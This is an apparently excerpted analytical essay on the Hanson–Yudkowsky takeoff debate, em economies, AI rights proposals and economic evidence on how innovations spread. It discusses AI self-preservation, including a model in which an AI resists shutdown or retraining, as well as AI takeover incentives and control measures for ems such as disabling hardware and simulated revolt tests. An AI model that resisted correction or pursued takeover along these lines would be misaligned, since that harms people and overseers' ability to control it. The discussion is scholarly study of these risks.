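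This argument is clever, but it assumes that people don't carry improvements from one AI to another. Human researchers can read about an algorithm and build it into a new system long before any AI can, and they also change employers. Several AIs might also become able to do AI research at about the same time and start exchanging ideas before any of them was far ahead. To rule this out, Yudkowsky needs the first AI to improve so quickly that even a close second is too late, and different architectures alone don't guarantee that. He himself accepted that AIs with the same architecture could exchange content if their makers designed them to, and he didn't expect translation to be much of a problem for superintelligences.

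Yudkowsky also described a smoother path, in which programmers who only partly understood intelligence would use huge amounts of hardware to bring an AI up to average human ability, and the AI would contribute little to its own improvement. He thought this was less likely than an AI that began stupid but fast and then improved itself, and wrote that it would count somewhat against him if it happened. Large language models have followed the smoother path more closely so far. But Yudkowsky expected that path to end in an intelligence explosion too, because he thought an AI could not become moderately smarter than any human and still not understand how it worked.

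### Three technology landscapes

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson's "Total Tech Wars" by describing three ways a leader might benefit from technology. The outcome depends on how steep progress is and whether the participants share it.

| Landscape | If participants keep discoveries secret | If participants share discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | No one can take everything | No one can take everything |
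| Steep | One pulls ahead through compound growth and dominates the others | The leader makes only a small part of the progress and can't dominate |
| Cliffs, or progress that is hard to share | One can take over | One may still get the option to take over |

People's beliefs can decide the outcome only in the steep landscape. Yudkowsky put nanotechnology there and AI in the landscape with cliffs. Even without a single decisive discovery, an AI project might leave the sharing agreement, keep following what the others published, and add its own private discoveries. It would then have everyone's progress, while the others would lack its private discoveries.

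Yudkowsky thought projects could change the outcome by signing binding agreements before anyone reached a cliff, and enforcing them by inspecting each other's source code or by constant monitoring. The three landscapes are only a way of sorting technologies. He put AI among the cliffs for the reasons he had already given: self-improvement, deep insights and incompatible designs.

### Ten for trading, a thousand for taking over

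To explain why an AI that could take over the world would choose to, Yudkowsky supposed that a non-friendly AI had just gained a decisive lead. It would get 10 "utilons", or units of whatever it values, if it shared its technology and traded, and 1,000 if it took over the universe. He expected it to take over, and thought that this followed from simple decision theory.

The numbers are invented, but the argument depends only on one being larger than the other. An AI that wants paperclips can make more of them from all the matter it can reach than from the share it would get by trading. That matter includes people, so it would use their atoms too. It doesn't need to hate anyone or fear an attack. Hanson's point about self-fulfilling beliefs therefore doesn't help here, because the AI would get more by taking everything even if everyone were calm and wanted to trade.

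Yudkowsky attached conditions to this. The AI must want something that more resources would help it get, must not already be bound by a treaty, and, most important, must already be sure of winning. If failure were worth nothing to it, the ratio of a hundred to one would make a takeover attractive at any chance of success above 1%. But a failed attack could easily leave it worse off than that, since it would lose its trading partners and might not survive. The comparison also assumes the AI already has its lead, so it can't show how the AI would get one. And Yudkowsky did not derive the 10 or the 1,000 from anything, so it is still unclear whether trade is worth so much less.

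### Good and bad singletons

In his reply of 30 November, "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky tried to separate the claim that one party could end up in control from the claim that this would be a disaster. He defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give a single party the option of becoming a singleton. Under this definition, the party might decline the option or use it well. His examples of possible singletons included a superintelligence, a world government, and something that worked like an operating system for the galaxy, which could be changed only if 80% of the population agreed.

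He thought the real danger was a future with no singleton. If many parties can physically attack each other, they have to spend enormous resources on defence. If nobody enforces property rights in space, they will race to grab whatever they can and send out copies of themselves to grab more. Hanson himself had described this kind of future in his 1998 paper "Burning the Cosmic Commons", and Yudkowsky thought it would waste most of the universe's potential.

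He also argued that some rules have to apply everywhere. To prevent slavery, a society needs some way to control what people do with their computers, because a computer might hold conscious minds. Yudkowsky imagined a mind descended from a serial killer that owned vast numbers of captive minds in a distant star system and defended them against any rescuer. A society of independent powers might be unable to stop such a mind. This is a good argument for some rules that nobody can escape, but he admitted that they might not require a singleton.

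Yudkowsky wanted some kind of global order even if he was wrong about local takeoff. If minds turned out to improve too slowly for one to take over, he would try to get ems to set up a constitution that a majority vote could change. He asked Hanson, in turn, what he would want if large, sudden leads turned out to be possible. Hanson agreed that people might well want a singleton if they could choose what sort, but he was wary of the total war that creating one might require.

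Yudkowsky objected strongly to that description. He asked how writing a computer program could be a declaration of war on the world, when he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket. Hanson answered that when a person steps on an ant, it might look like total war to the ant even if the person was hardly trying. He also used the example to warn against provoking a needless conflict, since the ant might be better at fighting back than the person expected.

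Yudkowsky is right that a single power need not be cruel, but he thought the AI that people were most likely to build would be bad for humans. He believed that a mind with randomly chosen goals would turn the universe into something worthless to humans, and that only very careful design could produce a good singleton. A good project would also have to finish before its rivals, although he expected the extra care to slow it down.

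### What Yudkowsky said later

Yudkowsky described the dispute in a more balanced way in 2013. He asked why, if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead. He answered that knowledge spreads across borders. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already discovered. Here he accepted Hanson's account of the human economy. He then set out two extreme versions of an intelligence explosion.

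In the most local version, a few leading projects publish little and have incompatible designs. One of them finds a basic improvement that the others lack, and its AI can use more and more hardware while acting as a single mind. Its abilities rise most steeply near the end, so a lead of seven days becomes large enough for the AI to shut down its competitors or limit their growth. In the most global version, many similar AIs trade code and ideas freely. Each earns much more by selling an innovation than by keeping it to itself, just as a novelist earns more by selling a book to thousands of readers. Those that fall behind grow faster because they can buy what the leaders have already found.

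Yudkowsky still leaned towards the local version, but his main reason was now the size of the returns an AI gets from using its intelligence to improve itself. If they are large enough, one AI wins whatever the other conditions are. He illustrated this with a case he did not find plausible himself, in which an AI finds a trick that makes it superintelligent in five seconds. A rival is very unlikely to find the same trick in those five seconds. The first AI would also have no reason to sell the trick, even for a billion dollars, because it could have far more by staying quiet until it had taken over.

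Yudkowsky now gave less weight to incompatible designs. He respected Hanson's argument that designs would become more alike, and he had noticed that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms. Both had moved him "significantly" towards thinking that a world of many trading AIs was "not completely unthinkable". He also thought the two versions might be close enough in likelihood for policy to decide between them, for example by giving a well-intentioned project more money and better researchers than its rivals.

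Much of Yudkowsky's evidence that the returns would stay high came from evolution. He argued that if each gain in intelligence had been much harder for evolution than the last, other species should have nearly caught up with humans. By comparison, millions of species are poisonous, and none has driven out the rest by having far better poison. But he also wrote, much as Hanson had in 2008, that humans' lead depended on useful genes not spreading to other primates. So the human example is evidence for fast improvement, but it is evidence for improvement confined to one AI only if an AI's discoveries are as hard to copy as genes were.

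Yudkowsky returned to trade in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). The sunlight that reaches the Earth would be about one two-billionth of a superintelligence's income, and he compared asking for it to asking Bernard Arnault for about $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault would refuse. Offering to trade for the sunlight would be like trying to sell Arnault a cookie for $77, which he would not buy if he could get one for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky granted that, under comparative advantage, a less productive country can still gain from trade. But this did not mean that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, according to the passage quoted in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*. The 2008 payoffs had covered the whole universe, and here he applied the same reasoning to a tiny part of it.

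Yudkowsky's most prominent later statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), the book's central claim is that the major AI companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than humans at everything, and that life on Earth will end if they succeed. This prediction is more definite than the one he made in 2013, but it is not a stronger version of the claim about local takeoff, because it could come true if one AI took over or if several AIs shared every discovery and divided the world between them.

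## The view that AIs would trade with each other and leave humans out

Even if innovations spread among AIs, as Hanson expected, and the AIs preferred trade to war, humans might still lose everything. Yudkowsky made this argument several times in 2008, as a fallback in case he was wrong about a single AI pulling ahead. In it, he granted much of what Hanson said about how AIs would treat each other, but denied that humans would benefit.

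### Improvements that humans can't install

In a comment under "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky supposed that many non-friendly AI projects had reached the same level and were trading improvements. Even if no AI cheated or outgrew another, they might agree on a compromise that suited them all, take off together and consume the biosphere. None of them would care about humans or anything humans find worthwhile.

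Yudkowsky gave his reasons the following week in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". He expected AIs with different designs to have trouble using each other's improvements, but he thought ems would have far more, because the human brain is undocumented, wasn't designed for upgrades, and works quite differently from anything that runs efficiently on modern processors. Biological humans could not install the improvements at all, and their neurons would still fire at most about a hundred times a second, however good the algorithms on sale became. He compared humans in this economy to a country where nobody can invest and which can't adopt any new technology. Such a country could not catch up by importing discoveries, as he later described China doing.

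The comparison is slightly overstated, because people can benefit from an invention without adding it to their own minds. A patient benefits from a vaccine that an AI designed, and a shareholder benefits when a firm run by AIs grows. But humans would find it harder and harder to offer useful work in return. Their welfare would then depend on what they owned and on whether the AIs respected their property rights.

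Yudkowsky also thought that dealing with humans would take AIs more effort than it was worth. He had once observed that, according to the theory of comparative advantage, unemployment should not exist, since everyone has something to offer. He attributed actual unemployment to taxes, minimum wages, the cost of training and supervising people, and above all lack of trust. He would have paid a stranger to do a dozen things for him if he could have trusted the stranger as much as himself. AIs' greater speed would make the problem worse. To a mind that thinks ten thousand times as fast as a person, an hour's conversation lasts more than a year. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would spend a year explaining an idea to a human who could barely grasp it, only to get a slow and probably wrong answer. He thought other minds might also refuse to rely on ems, because ems would keep the human brain's tendency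 to make mistakes.

The problem of speed is easy to solve, since a fast AI could leave a simple program to talk to the human while it does other work. Unreliable work is a harder problem, because the AI gains nothing by asking a human if checking the answer takes as much effort as producing it.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky imagines two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania. Each wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, and Freedonia is better at making both.

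| | Time to make 10 hotdogs | Time to make 15 buns | Total work without trade | Total work with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

When they trade, Freedonia spends 8 hours making 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 hotdogs, which would have taken it 9 hours to make. Sylvania spends 15 hours making those hotdogs and gets buns that would have taken it 20 hours to make. Both gain because they give up different amounts of one product to make the other. In the time it takes to make a hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, but Sylvania could make only 1.5.

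In the same example, the stronger party may gain little from trade. Suppose Sylvania is so keen to trade that it offers 20 hotdogs for the 30 buns. Sylvania would then work 50 hours, just as it would alone, and Freedonia would work 22. Sylvania could not accept worse terms, so Freedonia can save at most four hours by trading. If negotiating, shipping and checking the hotdogs took Freedonia five hours, it would lose by trading even on these terms.

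Freedonia might also want Sylvania's land. If it could save ten hours by farming that land itself, it would do better to take it than to trade, as long as the conquest took little enough work. The theorem can't rule this out, because it compares trading only with leaving each other alone. Yudkowsky made this point about the Europeans and the Native Americans.

He also pointed out that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. When cars replaced horses, comparative advantage did not keep the horses alive, because the work a horse could still do did not always pay for its hay. This danger is greatest for those who own nothing. Sylvania can always go back to working 50 hours in its own fields, so trade alone can't starve it, but the horses had no fields to go back to. A person without property has to buy food and shelter at prices that everyone else has bid up, and a wage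 can fall too low to cover them even though both sides gain from the job.

### Ems that can't pay their rent

Shulman's millions of redundant programmers are in the same position as the horses. Their wages are at subsistence because making another copy is profitable as long as an em earns more than the rent on its hardware. A slightly more productive em can then outbid the others for hardware, so small differences in skill determine which ems exist.

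Training makes the competition harsher. An em living at subsistence can't spare thousands of hours to study, so an investor pays for one em to learn a new skill and then copies it. The copies replace everyone who lacks the skill. The investor can choose among many ems to train, so it keeps most of the profit.

Humans could not live on wages in such an economy, but in Hanson's picture they could live on their investments. Shulman doubted that humans would keep those investments, because the em programmers facing eviction could look for allies among other ems who expected the same fate. He thought numbers, ability and access to weapons usually mattered more than legal ownership. Any method that made ems obedient enough to protect human wealth would also let a government raise an obedient population of ems and take over the world.

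Hanson answered that ordinary people in poor societies had accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of the unproductive elderly, mostly without totalitarian rule. He suggested several ways of preventing revolts:

- fit the hardware with devices that can track and disable it
- introduce new versions slowly, so that obsolete ems don't all have a reason to rebel at once
- train copies of the same em in different trades, so that some always survive
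- test ems in simulated revolts before hiring them
- let copies of the same em own the hardware and switch it off

Some ems might also insist on a guaranteed retirement, perhaps running slowly in a cheap virtual world. Shulman replied that methods like these were what he meant by powerful control. He asked how likely a secret government project with a six-month lead was to be able to use them to set up a singleton. Hanson gave no number but said that repossessing hardware and checking whether job candidates had a peaceful record were nowhere near enough to create a world dictatorship.

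Hanson's appeal to history is a reasonable answer to the fear of revolt, but it fits poorly with his wider view. Many of the societies he had in mind enforced property and contracts among their full members while enslaving or starving other people. If ems could get used to the mass deletion of other ems, they might also get used to the loss of humans.

### Groups of copies

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) later described a kind of cooperation that would depend much less on law. He argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related ems whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

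A group like this could save a copy of an em at its most alert, run a fresh copy for every short job, and delete each one when it finished. Shulman thought this might make ems several times as productive. The group could also teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the most successful and delete the rest. He noted that many philosophers hold views of personal identity that might make deletion easier to accept. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere.

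These groups affect whether innovations spread. Some improvements in training or brain software would work on any em, but others would work only on the lineage that discovered them. A group could spread a discovery to all its members by replacing its old copies with new ones, but outsiders might be unable to use it even if they stole it. Shulman pointed out that the more improvements worked only on one lineage, the larger the advantage of belonging to a group.

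Copies would trust each other just as easily, since they would start with the same motives. The group could inspect their software, in addition to using the loyalty tests and regular resets that Shulman suggested in 2008. Members would not need patents to stop each other from copying a valuable em too often, since they would all want the group to profit.

Shulman also explained how groups that distrusted each other could keep agreements. Each would contribute copies of its own members to joint inspection teams, housed in a program whose code everyone could read. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and any of them could raise the alarm. The groups would regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so the inspectors could visit military sites without taking secrets home. A large enough network of these teams would amount to a singleton, and Shulman thought it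 could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Biological humans could not serve on the teams, because nobody can reset them or read their motives from code. They could take part only through ems or AIs they trusted to act for them.

Shulman hoped that people could still influence the result by choosing and testing the first ems carefully. He also worried about what these groups might do in a war. Suppose one side could destroy the other with a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90% of its own population. Ems that valued their own survival would each face a 90% chance of death. A group whose members didn't mind being replaced could treat the loss like ordinary deletion and rebuild with captured hardware.

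This argument starts from ems, but Shulman (2010) applied it to intelligent software in general in a talk in Oxford that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that both evolution and human organisations produce strong loyalty in small groups and much weaker loyalty in large ones. As the parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. A group that keeps resetting its members also loses what they learn. If copies of one em adapt to different jobs, they may be hard to merge again. The em with the best average performance may also be worse at each job than an em that specialises in it.

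Hanson thought property, contracts and trade could provide most of the same gains with little effort. An em could agree before it was created that its life would end when it could no longer pay. A group of copies would need property law anyway, to stop other groups from robbing or enslaving it, and applying the same law among its own members would take little extra work.

Hanson's objection about merging is convincing for ems, and it gives a good reason to doubt that one lineage could do everything. But it doesn't rule out several large groups that specialise and make deals with each other. If humans are left out either way, it may not matter much to them whether AIs cooperate through shared values or through contracts.

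### Could AIs drop humans from their institutions?

Hanson thought leaving humans out would be dangerous for the AIs, because humans would own property under the same rules that prevented conflict among ems (emulations of human brains).

Yudkowsky answered that human cooperation also depends on an evolved sense of honour. He thought an economy of truly selfish people would collapse or spend far more on policing itself, as in failed states where the police stop buses to collect bribes from the passengers. He also thought Hanson had left out a key weak point, which is that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't leave each other behind than that they won't all leave humans behind. If AIs had no innate concern for living beings, he expected them to find it trivial to agree to write the "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans out of the system".

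Hanson replied that most economists would disagree. He argued that selfish people would have to spend more on cooperating with those around them, but that cooperation on the largest scale already depends on institutions, which AIs would want to preserve. He thought it was "far from easy" to organise the extermination of humans without damaging those institutions. He also asked why an AI should be completely selfish just because nobody had specifically designed it to be friendly.

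Neither of them explained in detail how the damage would happen. The AIs would probably start to wonder whose property would be taken next. If they agreed that anyone who contributes too little can lose their property, every AI that expects newer ones to overtake it would have a reason to object. In the economy Shulman described, nearly all AIs would expect that. AIs that had lent money to humans or owned businesses with them would lose out immediately.

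Portugal's history shows that seizing one group's assets can hurt others. The Inquisition took the assets of its victims, including merchants of Jewish descent, and used those assets to find more victims. A foreign lender could not recover a debt from a merchant in the Inquisition's prisons, according to the historian Pieter Emmer, quoted in an article on rights for AIs by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. Foreigners therefore became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. This supports Hanson's claim that robbing one group damages trade for others. But the seizures continued because the Inquisition was largely independent and kept the money, while the rest of the country bore the losses.

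AIs could reduce the damage by choosing a rule that threatened none of them, for example that only digital minds can own property. The line between AIs and humans would be clear if the AIs were nothing like humans, but much less clear if they were ems, some of whom might be copies of living people, so Hanson's argument is stronger for ems than for other AIs. The AIs could also announce the change in advance and compensate any AI that had claims on human property. If they had something like Shulman's inspection teams, they could trust each other's promises whatever had happened to the humans.

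None of this would be possible while AIs still depended on computers that humans owned and courts that humans ran. The protection Hanson described would therefore be strongest early on and weaken as AIs built their own ways of enforcing agreements.

Sparing humans would also take a smaller share of the AIs' income as they grew richer. Suppose that seizing the Earth's sunlight, which Yudkowsky put at one two-billionth of a superintelligence's income, had a one-in-a-million chance of starting a conflict in which the AIs would lose 1% of their income. The expected loss would be about twenty times the sunlight's value. So Hanson's argument works even if the risk to the institutions is very small. Yudkowsky's billionaire, who won't give away $77 for nothing, might well pay it to avoid a lawsuit. But if the AIs saw even a one-in-a-million chance that humans would cause serious trouble later, for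 example by building a rival AI, they would have an equally good reason to get rid of them or keep them powerless.

### Property and contracts for AIs

Hanson assumed that AIs would share a legal system with humans, but today the law treats them as the property of the companies that make them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving capable AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them.

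They argue that present law pushes humans and AIs towards conflict. A company that finds its AI has the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has a reason to resist, because either would stop it from pursuing those goals. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is each side's best choice whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, since it already expects to be shut down. Promising never to shut it down doesn't help much either, because it can't be sure that humans will keep the promise as AIs become more capable. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't solve the problem, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue.

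Salib and Goldstein suggest many small contracts instead. For instance, people might give an AI some computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each deal leaves both sides a little richer, and an attack would end all future deals. With the invented payoffs in their model, the world is worth at most 6,000 without contracts and 10,000 when both sides keep trading. The AI needs property rights to keep what it earns, and the right to sue so that people can't bargain by threatening to destroy it. Once it owns something, the law can also punish it with fines.

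They support this with evidence that trade discourages violence among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. But in all these cases both sides were human, and neither could do everything better than the other.

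Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails once humans have nothing to offer. AIs might buy human land and other resources for a while, but only until they had what they wanted, so human labour has to stay valuable. They expect AIs eventually to do every useful job more efficiently than people, and they rely on comparative advantage after that. Their example is Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still hires an accountant for $300, because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. They cite the economist Noah Smith, who argued in 2024 that people could likewise keep their jobs because AIs would have much more valuable things to do.

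Alice hires the accountant because her time is limited. AIs can copy themselves, so Salib and Goldstein ask what else might limit them. If the limit is computer chips, an AI that only wants to find prime numbers might hire people to maintain its servers, so that it could use all its chips for mathematics. In return, it could give them things it can easily produce, such as the formula for a vaccine. If the limit is energy, the AI would have no reason to hire people, because they need energy too and it would use less by doing the work itself. It would then have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

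The favourable case may not last. AIs short of chips would build more until something else ran short. Chip factories and data centres need energy and land, which people also need. Even before then, the wages that AIs found worth paying people might not be enough to live on.

Another difficulty is that trade keeps the peace in Salib and Goldstein's model only if neither side knows when trade will end. If AIs can predict roughly when human work will become worthless, they will know they have nothing to lose by attacking after that date. Humans will know this too and may attack first, which gives the AIs a reason to attack even earlier.

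The model also treats AIs as one side and humans as the other. If there are many AIs and they mostly trade with each other, destroying humans would end only a small part of their trade, and the rest of their economy could carry on. Like Freedonia, they would compare what they could take from humans with what they earned from human customers and workers.

Hanson's argument about institutions suggests that these rights might also give AIs a reason to protect the legal system, even if they no longer needed human workers. An AI with savings in a bank and contracts enforced by human courts would lose them if those courts collapsed. The essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* goes further and suggests giving AIs ownership of themselves when they ask for it, with the long-term aim of bringing them into the legal system. It contrasts this with Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris's work on AI control,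 which tries to stop AIs with bad goals from gaining that much freedom. Rights might give AIs a reason to keep the peace, but they would also let AIs build up wealth, which they could use to set up courts that excluded humans.

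## How fast innovations spread between firms and countries

Hanson expected an AI's innovations to leak because human innovations do. Economists have studied these leaks for decades and call them "spillovers" when some of an innovation's benefits reach people who did not pay for it. They have tried to measure how soon rivals learn about new products, how much of the benefit the innovator keeps, and how long a technology takes to reach other countries. Their results mostly support Hanson, but they come from economies in which people change jobs and anyone can buy a product and take it apart.

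### Why ideas are hard to keep

If one family eats a loaf of bread, no other family can eat it, but any number of bakers can use the same recipe at once. Economists call bread a "rival" good and the recipe a "non-rival" one. A new recipe may take years to work out, but letting another baker use it then costs very little.

An inventor can try to keep an invention secret, but has to use it to earn anything from it. That usually means teaching employees how it works, telling suppliers what to deliver and putting the product on sale. Selling the idea directly is also hard because, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962, buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Patents partly solve this by giving the inventor a temporary monopoly, but the inventor has to publish the invention to get a patent.

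Ideas also spread when skilled people move. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, emigrated to the United States despite a British law against it and rebuilt the spinning machinery there largely from memory. A supplier that improves a machine for one customer can sell it to that customer's competitors. Rivals can buy a product and work out how it was made, or steal the plans.

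Some firms even help their competitors on purpose. Eric von Hippel's *The Sources of Innovation* (1988) explained that much of what engineers need to know is too specialised to have been published. They can work it out themselves, which is slow and expensive, or ask someone who already knows, often at a competing firm. Von Hippel found that engineers at American steel mills regularly gave rivals such help and expected the same in return. He argued that these swaps make sense when the know-how gives neither firm a large advantage. This supports Hanson's picture of thousands of small insights spreading through an industry, but gives little reason to think a firm would share a discovery that could put it far ahead.

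### How soon rivals find out

Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, published the best-known study of these leaks in 1985. Using data from 100 American firms, he found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Once it had been developed, they generally had detailed information about how it worked within about a year. Rivals would therefore usually know about a three-year project well before it was finished.

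That is fast, but a firm that knows how a product works still has to work out how to make it. In 1981 Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner estimated that imitating a new product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long.

Patents did not do much to prevent imitation. Mansfield reported in a later review, *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*, that in one study competitors had imitated 60% of the successful patented innovations within four years of their introduction. Patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%, with increases of about 30% for prescription drugs and about 7% in electronics and machinery. Mansfield also asked 100 firms in 12 industries what share of their inventions they would not have developed or introduced without patents. The share reached 30% only in pharmaceuticals and chemicals.

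Firms have other ways to protect themselves. They can earn most of the profit from some innovations before an imitator has anything to sell. They can also use secrecy, which American manufacturers came to rely on much more to protect new products after the early 1980s. Mansfield cited an argument by Richard Nelson and two other economists that new processes are often easier to hide than new products because they stay inside the factory. This bears on Hanson's question because an AI's methods for improving itself would be processes. Mansfield's 1985 figure of about a year covered both processes and products, so human firms apparently struggle to hide processes too, but they need people to run those processes, and those people can reveal them.

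Another measure of the delay is how long researchers take to cite each other's work. According to *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, the most common lag between a scientific paper from one firm and a citation by another averaged 3.3 years. The same method gave 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. Academic science spread faster, in about three years, which suggests that the academic habit of rewarding whoever publishes first helps ideas spread.

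These lags are longer than Mansfield's because a citation appears only after someone has learned of the idea, used it and published the result. So Hanson's "soon" might mean a year for a rival to find out what the leader has done, and several years to use it.

### Who gets the benefit

If innovations leak, innovators should keep only a small part of the value they create. William Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, tried to measure that part for the United States. He concluded that Schumpeterian profits, which firms make by keeping some of the returns from their innovations, are a minuscule fraction of the total benefit to society. In a 2004 version of the study, he estimated the fraction at about 2.2%, so an innovation worth $100 to society would bring its innovator about $2.

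Most of the remaining $98 goes to customers, who get better or cheaper products, so Nordhaus's figure is weaker evidence that knowledge spreads easily than is often assumed. A customer can gain a lot from a new drug without learning how to make it. An AI that sold cheap drugs and hid its methods might also keep only a small share of the benefit, and its rivals would be no closer to catching up. The figure is still indirect evidence of imitation, because a firm that competitors couldn't copy could usually charge more.

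Mansfield also compared the returns to society and to the innovator from about 20 innovations, mostly of average importance. The median return to society was 56% a year on the money invested. The gap between the two returns was usually larger for more important innovations and for those that rivals could imitate cheaply. This counts against the idea that a firm can easily keep the value of a great discovery to itself. But Mansfield warned that the sample was small and old. It also contained no discovery on the scale that Yudkowsky had in mind.

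Spillovers between firms are hard to measure because a firm can learn from a rival's research but also lose customers to the rival's new products. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects with data on American firms. They measured how close firms were in technology by the fields in which the firms held patents, and how close they were in the market by the industries in which they sold. Two firms might patent similar electronics but sell to different customers, so each could learn from the other without losing sales.

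Firms in a promising field may all do well at the same time even if none learns from the others. To address this problem, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives for research. When a tax change leads one firm to spend more on research, and firms with similar technology then do better, the cause is less likely to be a new opportunity that they all noticed at once.

They found that the gains from learning outweighed lost sales by so much that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. This is better evidence for Hanson's view than Nordhaus's figure is, because it is about firms gaining from other firms' knowledge. But the firm still gets up to half of the benefit, which is a strong reason to do the research.

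Bloom and colleagues also found that small firms' research benefited other firms less, because small firms more often work in technological niches. If AI designs stayed as incompatible as Yudkowsky expected, each project would be in its own niche, and the average spillover between American firms would be a poor guide to how far AI innovations would spread. The average would be a much better guide if developers settled on common standards.

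### Distance and borders

Knowledge tends to reach nearby inventors first. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, compared patents that cited an earlier patent with similar patents that did not, because inventors in the same industry often live near each other anyway. The citing patents were more likely to come from the same country and state as the original, and especially from the same metropolitan area. This local advantage faded only slowly.

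Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean questioned part of this result in 2005. When they chose comparison patents from narrower technical categories, most of the evidence for an advantage within states and cities disappeared, although the effect of national borders remained. *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* later covered patents granted between 1976 and 2006, with citations up to 2015. The local advantage had grown since the 1980s despite the internet, so easier communication alone evidently doesn't spread knowledge evenly.

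Innovations have taken much longer to spread between countries than between firms. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) uses data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag varied a lot between countries and technologies and was shorter for newer technologies. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

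Mansfield's figure of one year and the much longer figure of forty-five years measure different things. A rival firm in the same industry already has engineers, equipment and customers, and it will lose money if it falls behind. People in a poor country may know about railways but lack the money to build one. Their government may also block a technology, or wages may be so low that a labour-saving machine isn't worth buying. The longer figure therefore reflects the obstacles to using an innovation more than anyone's ability to keep it secret.

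Even after a technology arrives in a country, people may hardly use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* covers 25 major technologies in 139 countries, and looks separately at when each technology arrived and how intensively it was used. A country with one telephone exchange has adopted the telephone, even if most of its people don't have one. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrive, but falling further behind in how much they use them. So the leader's advantage can grow even when an innovation spreads everywhere.

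Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *Technology Diffusion and Postwar Growth*, found that the countries that gained most ground on the United States after the Second World War had also begun to adopt new technologies faster. Adoption tended to speed up more in countries that received more American economic aid and technical assistance, though this correlation can't show how much the help mattered. A leader sometimes wants others to catch up. The United States had political reasons to help its allies recover, but a non-friendly AI might have no such reason to help its rivals or humans.

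### What a follower needs to know already

A firm can have all the information it needs and still be unable to use it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise that outside information is valuable, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. For example, a chemist can learn a lot from a rival's patent that a baker wouldn't understand.

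Firms that do their own research are therefore better at using other people's. A firm that stops doing research to save money and waits to copy the leader may soon be unable to understand what it is copying. But a firm that is only slightly behind can gain a great deal from a leak, since it already has nearly all the knowledge it needs.

Some of that knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but can't fully put it into words. Someone who can ride a bicycle may be unable to write instructions that would stop a beginner falling off. In a factory or laboratory, tacit knowledge might be the feel of a well-adjusted machine, or a habit that nobody has noticed is important.

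The sociologist Harry Collins documented a case of this in 1974. Canadian scientists had announced a new kind of powerful gas laser, the TEA laser, in 1970, and several British laboratories wanted to build one. The design wasn't secret, and no law stopped them from copying it. They were expert groups with published papers and other written information about the design, but nobody Collins spoke to had made the laser work from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already built one.

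This is what Hanson called a barrier to leaks, although it is much weaker than the one between species. A British physicist could learn what was missing by visiting a laboratory with a working laser, whereas a chimpanzee could not learn to be human by visiting a village. Most of the evidence on spillovers concerns followers like the physicist, who think in much the same way as the leader and lack only a few pieces of knowledge. If, as Yudkowsky claimed, biological humans could not install an AI's improvements, their absorptive capacity would be close to zero, and no study of firms or countries has included a follower like that.

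### What might change with AIs

An AI that does research for its owner cannot resign and take what it knows to a competitor, as a human employee can. People on the project who understood the AI's findings could still do so. This would happen less as the AI took over more of the research, and could stop if its discoveries became too complicated for the staff to explain.

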